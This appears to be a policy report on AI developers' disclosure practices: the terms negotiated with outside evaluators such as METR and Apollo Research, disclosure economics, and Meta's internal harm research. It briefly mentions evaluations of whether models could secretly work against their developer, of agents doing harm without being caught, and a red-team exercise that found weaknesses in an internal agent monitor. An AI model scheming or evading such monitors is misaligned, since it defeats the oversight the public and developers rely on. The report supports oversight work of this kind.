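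On 29 September President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page with four safety measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord did not specify who should choose the evaluators, what they could see or who could edit their reports, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate these terms themselves.

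### Control over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, more than three weeks after Amodei's promise. It cited two people familiar with the negotiations. By 8 October Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks. Reuters also saw an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

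Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice and lets evaluators disclose whether it has made major redactions.

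Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remained off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three tiers:

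- Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some information.
- METR, so far alone in the top tier, has similar publication rights and an employee's level of access.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic was also in early talks that might lead to an evaluation by Hugging Face, a company the AI industry had put at risk.

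Redactions soon affected METR's report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's statement that the public version omitted some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it showed.

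### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November and linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord. thezvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring still needs agreement on its scope |
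| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
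| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed on publication. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its report, but it cannot publish what the engineer said.

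METR had asked for much more. On 14 October it proposed that developers should let investigators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, noted that for experiments on unreleased models, METR's researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes work that includes analysing a developer's internal incidents, asking whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught, and measuring how much AI is speeding up its research. OpenAI granted access to one training run and admitted in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than the broad survey METR had proposed.

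Access to staff was particularly disputed. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that OpenAI has a list of approved employees, and that if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

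OpenAI had also recently fired three safety employees, which may make others reluctant to talk. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and he described the November terms as a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi agreed that the terms fell well short of the promise, and noted that none of the four assessors would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Still, he welcomed the programme as a voluntary first step.

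### Trade secrets and independence

The companies' case for control is that employee-level access could expose their secrets. Someone who watches a training run learns how a company trains its models, which would be very useful to a rival. METR works with several rivals, and the companies fear that evaluators' staff could take secrets from one to another. The people who spoke to Reuters said the negotiators had discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

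Attackers can also steal a developer's secrets from an honest evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models from it and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but each additional organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives thieves another target. Some of those secrets could also help people misuse AI. Technology companies routinely forbid contractors to publish confidential material, so AI developers can fairly say that their restrictions are normal. No American law requires developers to admit evaluators, so a developer that fears a leak can refuse them all, which would leave the public with less information than a redacted report provides.

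Embedded evaluators need independence because their reports are supposed to tell the public what it could not safely rely on the developer to disclose. The reports can't do that if the developer chooses the evaluator, sets the questions, approves the witnesses and edits the report. Even without an explicit threat, evaluators know that they could lose their access. "They know that it comes at a cost," Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters. The Hugging Face investigators' admission about their drafting suggests that even people who take no money from the company feel this pressure.

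Secrecy can also hide the evidence investigators most need, because the details of how a company trained a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaved. Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. That comparison supports the critics, because a bank cannot choose its examiners or limit them to one department.

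Companies and outside evaluators have reached a partial compromise in which a company can keep evidence secret, but the evaluator controls the conclusion and can tell readers when something important is missing. Anthropic's terms for METR and OpenAI's for Apollo both work roughly this way, protecting trade secrets without letting the company suppress unfavorable conclusions. Narrow investigations can also produce useful results. In October, after three weeks of trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported several new weaknesses in it.

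But an evaluator can object to a redaction only if it has seen the redacted material. If OpenAI had ended the Hugging Face investigation after the planned two days, the investigators would have published conclusions based on 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and no redaction would have shown that 1,000 or so others existed. Evaluators need more than a right to publish to avoid this problem, and a right to ask for more data might solve it. METR has some freedom to ask for more at Anthropic and, within a single training run, at OpenAI.

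Neither company's arrangement shows evaluators much about how the public uses AI. Anthropic keeps customer data off limits, so if a chatbot update were harming users, METR's six employees at Anthropic would have no more access to those users' conversations than other outsiders. OpenAI's first assessments cover models in training and models used internally.

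## Why developers disclose little: incentives, costs and legitimate reasons

AI developers have mostly not revealed the quality of their products in use. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published arguments that sellers will reveal the quality of their products even if no law requires it. The argument depends on several conditions, and much of the reason AI developers disclose so little is that some of those conditions don't hold for AI.

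### Why silence should not last

Suppose five companies sell medical chatbots that give one, two, three, four and five dangerous answers per 1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they assume the average, three, for any company that doesn't publish its rate. The company with a rate of one therefore gains by publishing. Buyers then assume an average of 3.5 for the four silent companies, so those with rates of two and three publish as well. The average for the last two is 4.5, which gives the company with a rate of four a reason to publish, and buyers can then infer that the last company's rate is five. Economists call this *unravelling*.

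*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why unravelling often fails in practice. Unravelling requires sellers to know the quality of their own products and be able to prove it at no cost, and buyers to take silence as a bad sign.

A chatbot's developer may meet none of these conditions. It usually has not measured how much harm its answers do, because most of the harm happens outside the conversation. If it did publish a rate of dangerous advice in use, people without access to the conversations could not tell whether the figure was honest or invented.

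Buyers also tend to be too trusting. In an experimental game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had private information and could choose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback, because plausible mistakes are hard to notice.

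Two other conditions matter for AI. The first is that buyers must care about the quality in question, but the person harmed is sometimes not the buyer. For example, a court's speech recognition software may garble the words of a defendant who did not choose it. The second is that bad news about one product must not put people off all of them. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who all avoided publicising the long-term harm even if some brands were less harmful than others. A developer whose users have an unusually low rate of emotional dependence might likewise keep quiet, for fear of making people wary of chatbots in general.

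### When buyers cannot tell ignorance from concealment

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold information from shareholders. In its model, some managers have nothing to disclose, and outsiders do not know which. The same reasoning applies to product safety.

Let each company's quality be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and let buyers pay whatever quality they expect. Half of the companies have measured their quality. One that finds a value of 0.3 can say nothing, and buyers will think it may never have measured. One that finds 0.8 will publish. The cut-off between the two, *x*, is the value at which a company does equally well either way, so it must equal the average quality of all silent companies. If a share *m* of companies have measured,

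*x* = [(1 − *m*) × ½ + *m* × *x* × *x*/2] ÷ [(1 − *m*) + *m* × *x*].

When *m* is one half, *x* is about 0.41. Among 100 companies, for example, the 50 that never measured have an average quality of 0.5. About 21 others measured, found a value below 0.41 and kept quiet, and their average is about 0.21. The average for all 71 silent companies is about 0.41, which matches *x*.

| Companies that have measured | Cut-off for publishing | Silent because they never measured, per 100 companies | Silent because of a bad result, per 100 companies |
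|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 90 | 5 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 50 | 21 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 10 | 22 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 1 | 9 |

A company loses little by staying silent when few companies measure, because buyers value it almost as highly as an average company. When 90% measure, about two thirds of the silent companies are hiding something, so buyers value all of them less.

In this simple version, a company still gains from measuring in private. If half of the companies have measured, a company that measures gets 0.59 on average, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one, while a company that does not measure gets 0.41. The gain of about 0.17 has to outweigh both the cost of the study and the risk that a bad result comes out later in court or through a leak. Otherwise, the company is better off not measuring.

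A law that requires companies to publish whatever they have measured can make this worse. Buyers then know that a silent company has not measured, and they value it at 0.5. A company that measures also gets 0.5 on average, because it can no longer hide a bad result. Since it gains nothing from measuring, even a small cost will deter it. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find a similar effect in a fuller model, where a company that knows its product's risk can set a better price. The company therefore still gains something from measuring, but less than if it could keep the result to itself. They conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had been more favourable to compulsory disclosure by sellers, arguing that sellers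 who may stay silent spend too much on information.

A duty to measure works differently, because developers can no longer plead ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly control how much companies measure, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. Similarly, a rule that made developers estimate how often their chatbots give dangerous medical advice would produce that figure and perhaps nothing on loneliness. It would still achieve more than a duty to report only the harm that a developer happens to hear about. The European Code of Practice requires both incident reports and monitoring, and the theory implies that monitoring is probably the more important of the two.

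### Liability for known harm

In many lawsuits over dangerous products, the result depends partly on what the company knew or should have known. An internal study that finds harm can become the plaintiffs' best evidence, especially if the company then changed nothing. A court can also blame a company for failing to look, but showing a jury a memo is much easier than proving what a study that was never done would have found.

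Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Staying ignorant of a risk does not reduce what it owes, and Polinsky and Shavell point out that a company that knows the risk can include it in the price. Strict liability would not solve the whole problem for chatbots, because someone would still have to prove that the chatbot's advice caused the harm.

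Strauss and colleagues expect that developers could face legal claims if they disclosed logs or training data. They think researchers will probably need safe harbours from liability to get access to such data. A broad safe harbour could leave injured people without compensation. A narrower one might prevent plaintiffs from using the fact that a company shared data with researchers, but still let them demand the underlying records.

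The evidence that fear of lawsuits stops AI developers from studying harm is mostly indirect. Rao and colleagues cite earlier research that lists legal exposure among the obstacles to openness, but this does not show that any developer cancelled a study on its lawyers' advice. Lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users were in distress two months after Adam Raine's parents sued it, by which time staying silent had also become embarrassing.

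### What Meta did after its research leaked

Social media companies have faced this choice for longer, and lawsuits have made some of their internal discussions public. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published research on Instagram and teenagers that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked from Facebook, now called Meta. The next day the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, emailed his senior managers and asked whether the company should stop researching harm to its users' mental health, according to *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026).

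Zuckerberg thought Meta deserved praise for studying such problems, but Punto Informatico's *Zuckerberg invidia Apple* reports his complaint that journalists used the research to accuse the company of doing too little. He also felt that Meta looked worse than its competitors because it reported more child abuse material. AppleInsider's *Mark Zuckerberg continues to blame Apple for Meta's problems* quotes him writing that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", which he believed had worked well for Apple. Some of his staff felt the same, and Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* describes employees asking why nobody demanded to see internal research from YouTube, Twitter or TikTok.

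Meta's leadership let its research into social harms continue but centralised it and supervised it more closely. Infobae's *Zuckerberg (Meta) sopesó dejar de investigar daños sociales en sus plataformas* (2026) reports that several executives defended the research, including David Ginsberg, a vice-president who wanted to keep it separate from concerns about the company's image.

In 2023 Meta published joint studies with outside academics on social media and the 2020 American election. Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media and Democracy* (2023) that it had no power to restrict their findings. Michael Wagner, who observed the project independently, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he said the project was not a model for others because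 the researchers had "independence by permission", which Meta could have withheld.

Research on teenagers seems to have met more resistance. Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study the effect of social media on teenagers' health, according to court documents released in October 2026 and described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*. According to a claim made at a trial two months earlier, Instagram employees limited how much of the service's data on teenage safety its head, Adam Mosseri, saw. He testified that this was "news to me" (Bell, 2026). If the claim is true, a company can hold damaging data that the person in charge knows little about.

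A company can also keep doing research but choose studies that are unlikely to find harm. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, argues that the new documents contain explicit plans to do this. For example, if the most likely harm is to heavy users over a year, a company that wanted a reassuring result could study average users for a week and report accurate numbers that show little harm.

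The leak cannot explain all of Meta's reluctance, because some of the disputed research began earlier. In 2020 the company started Project Mercury, in which people stopped using Facebook for a week. They reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta closed the project. American school districts claim that Meta buried the result, as Jacobs reports in *Meta shut down an internal study that linked Facebook use to worse mental health*. Meta replies that the method was flawed, and staff had suggested at the time that negative press about social media had influenced the participants. The objection is reasonable, since participants knew they had left Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But a better study could have addressed it, and according to the court filings Meta did not commission one.

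The leak seems to have made Meta more guarded about its research without ending it. That conclusion rests on one company, and largely on documents that its opponents chose because they were damaging. Nobody can know how much research Meta would have done without the leak. A company that never studied the problem, as Zuckerberg supposed of Apple, would have no embarrassing research to reveal, so lawsuits are unlikely to expose companies that avoided the subject.

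### Competition, cost and lack of demand

A developer that publishes a failure rate before its competitors do may lose customers to a worse product. Strauss and colleagues argue that commercial competition leads developers to put an engaging product ahead of research on its wider effects. Attendees at workshops NIST held in 2025 made similar complaints, according to Rao and colleagues. They described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and too few rules or rewards to make developers and deployers worry about harm to people. One attendee said that customers have to want monitoring, or they have no reason to pay extra for it.

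Competition may also affect reports on testing, where developers are usually more open. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*, an opinion piece from May 2025, notes that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before any information on its safety tests, and that OpenAI issued no system card for GPT-4.1. Both cases are consistent with a rush to release but do not prove there was one.

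Cost is a good reason for only some of the gaps. At the price Anthropic gave for Clio, sorting a billion conversations by topic would cost about half a million dollars, which a large developer can easily afford. Finding out what happened to users is far more expensive. Suppose one person in 10,000 goes to hospital because of a medicine mistake in a given month, and a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot doubles that risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 235,000 people with the chatbot and as many without it. If each person costs $20 to recruit and follow, answering that one question would cost more than $9 million.

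Some obstacles arise inside the organisation. An attendee at the NIST workshops said that a company can take months to approve even a study that is exempt from the rules on human subjects. Others had trouble finding qualified staff. Attendees also mentioned the "streetlight effect", the tendency to look where data are easy to get. This may help explain why developers publish more about the topics of conversations than about their consequences.

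If all developers had to publish, they would have less competitive reason to withhold information, because no company would lose customers by going first. This requirement would not reduce the cost of finding out what happens to users. Public funding, or a joint study paid for by several developers, would help more with that.

### Users' privacy and business contracts

People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and removing names from their conversations does not reliably protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that the times and details in an incident report could identify the user of an AI agent. They also cite a warning that software for detecting personal information mostly misses sensitive content in sexual role-play. Monitoring can also intrude on privacy, because a company has to examine private conversations to count the ones about suicide.

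Even totals can reveal something about one person. If a hospital's chatbot supplier reports that 41 employees asked about addiction in March and 40 in April, and a nurse was the only employee who left in between, her colleagues may infer that she had asked about it. The supplier can prevent this by withholding counts for small groups and rounding the rest. These measures barely affect the accuracy of national figures. Rounding a count of five million medical conversations to the nearest 1,000 changes it by at most 0.01%.

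Privacy is therefore a strong reason not to publish conversations, but a weak reason to withhold totals, trends and the error rates of the software that produced those figures. For research that has to link conversations to health records, a developer could ask volunteers for consent and let approved researchers analyze the data on a secure computer, taking away only the results.

Contracts with business customers are another obstacle to disclosure. A law firm or bank may buy an AI service because the developer promises not to examine or share its data. Rao and colleagues cite a study that found such promises may prevent companies from sharing information. The published studies of Claude and ChatGPT leave out most business use, so outsiders know least about the uses these contracts cover.

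A developer can keep its promises to customers and still publish the number of requests from each industry, if no single customer accounts for much of the total. New contracts could allow it to publish more. For example, ten pharmacy chains could agree to let their chatbot supplier publish the total number of questions they received about combining medicines and the total number of dangerous answers they confirmed, without naming any chain. The chains would have to supply the count of dangerous answers.

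### Trade secrets and security

Usage data can be commercially valuable. If a developer revealed that requests from insurers had tripled in a quarter, its competitors would know to target insurers. Details of its largest customers or of the computing power each request needs could also help them. A developer could protect most of this information by publishing broad ranges after a delay of six months or a year and giving exact figures only to a regulator.

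However, companies do not always treat such numbers as secret. OpenAI has announced how many people use ChatGPT each week and how many of them ask about health. If those figures can be public, it is hard to argue that the share of health conversations with a dangerous answer is a trade secret. A competitor might quote a bad rate in its advertising, but that would be ordinary competition on quality.

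Security justifies stricter limits on disclosure. If a developer announced that it reviews an account after five requests for malicious software, attackers would stop at four. Detailed descriptions of successful attacks are also dangerous until developers have fixed the weakness, but a developer could send the technical details to regulators and affected companies at once and publish them after the fix. Attackers would gain little from knowing how many accounts were closed, for what broad type of misuse, and what share of closures were reversed on appeal.

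### Numbers that mislead

In August 2026 a senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury that the company should not publish its research on users. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a 2021 leak had convinced him people would misinterpret and misrepresent the research.

He had a point, because the best-known number from the leak, 32%, has been reported in two ways. Punto Informatico describes it as the share of all teenage girls who said that Instagram made them feel worse about their bodies when they already felt bad. Infobae describes it as a share of only the girls who already felt bad. If 400 out of 1,000 girls felt bad about their bodies, the first version means 320 girls and the second means 128. Neither version shows how the girls would have felt without Instagram.

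Zuckerberg's complaint about reports of child abuse material also describes a real problem. Suppose one company has 100 serious cases on its service and finds 90 of them, while another has 200 and finds 20. If both publish only the cases they found, the more careful company looks more than four times as bad, although it has half as many cases. Car manufacturers whose vehicles automatically send back crash data have the same problem.

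These are reasons to publish more alongside the number. A developer can state who was in the sample, how it defined a case, how many cases its software misses and what happened in a comparison group. It can also ask independent researchers to check the detection rate, which would correct the false impression in the example above. If all developers used the same definitions, journalists could compare companies instead of quoting the worst number from the company that discloses the most. Some people would still misuse the results, but people also misuse medical research, and few would want drug companies to keep side effects secret for that reason.

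### Incentives to be open

Some sellers gain by disclosing. Dranove and Jin mention the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, founded in the United States in 1894, which tested electrical devices for a fee and so let good manufacturers distinguish themselves from bad ones. They also repeat the common view that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* helped Japanese carmakers break into the American market in the 1970s. A lesser-known AI developer with a safer product could benefit from independent tests in the same way. The tester's incentives also matter, since rating agencies that bond issuers chose and paid may have been too generous before the 2008 financial crisis.

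Waymo's publication of its driverless mileage fits the theory. The company has a good safety record, anyone can check its crashes against official reports, and publishing the figures helps it win over passengers and regulators. But other major robotaxi operators have not followed, so one company publishing good results was not enough to start the unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

Publishing good results can also create an expectation that a company will keep publishing. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that a company may stay silent in a good year because it fears having to disclose a worse result later. OpenAI's critics did ask it to publish its mental health estimates regularly. Developers could avoid some of this pressure by agreeing on a schedule and a method in advance, so that people don't infer anything from the decision to publish.

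Business customers may be able to insist on more disclosure. The three companies that scored highest on the 2025 transparency index all sell mainly to businesses, which suggests but does not prove that these customers ask for information. A hospital could refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier reports failures at other hospitals and gives notice of every update. People who use a free chatbot have no contract to negotiate, and few are likely to choose a chatbot by its error rate. Customer demand for disclosure is therefore probably weakest for the most widely used products.
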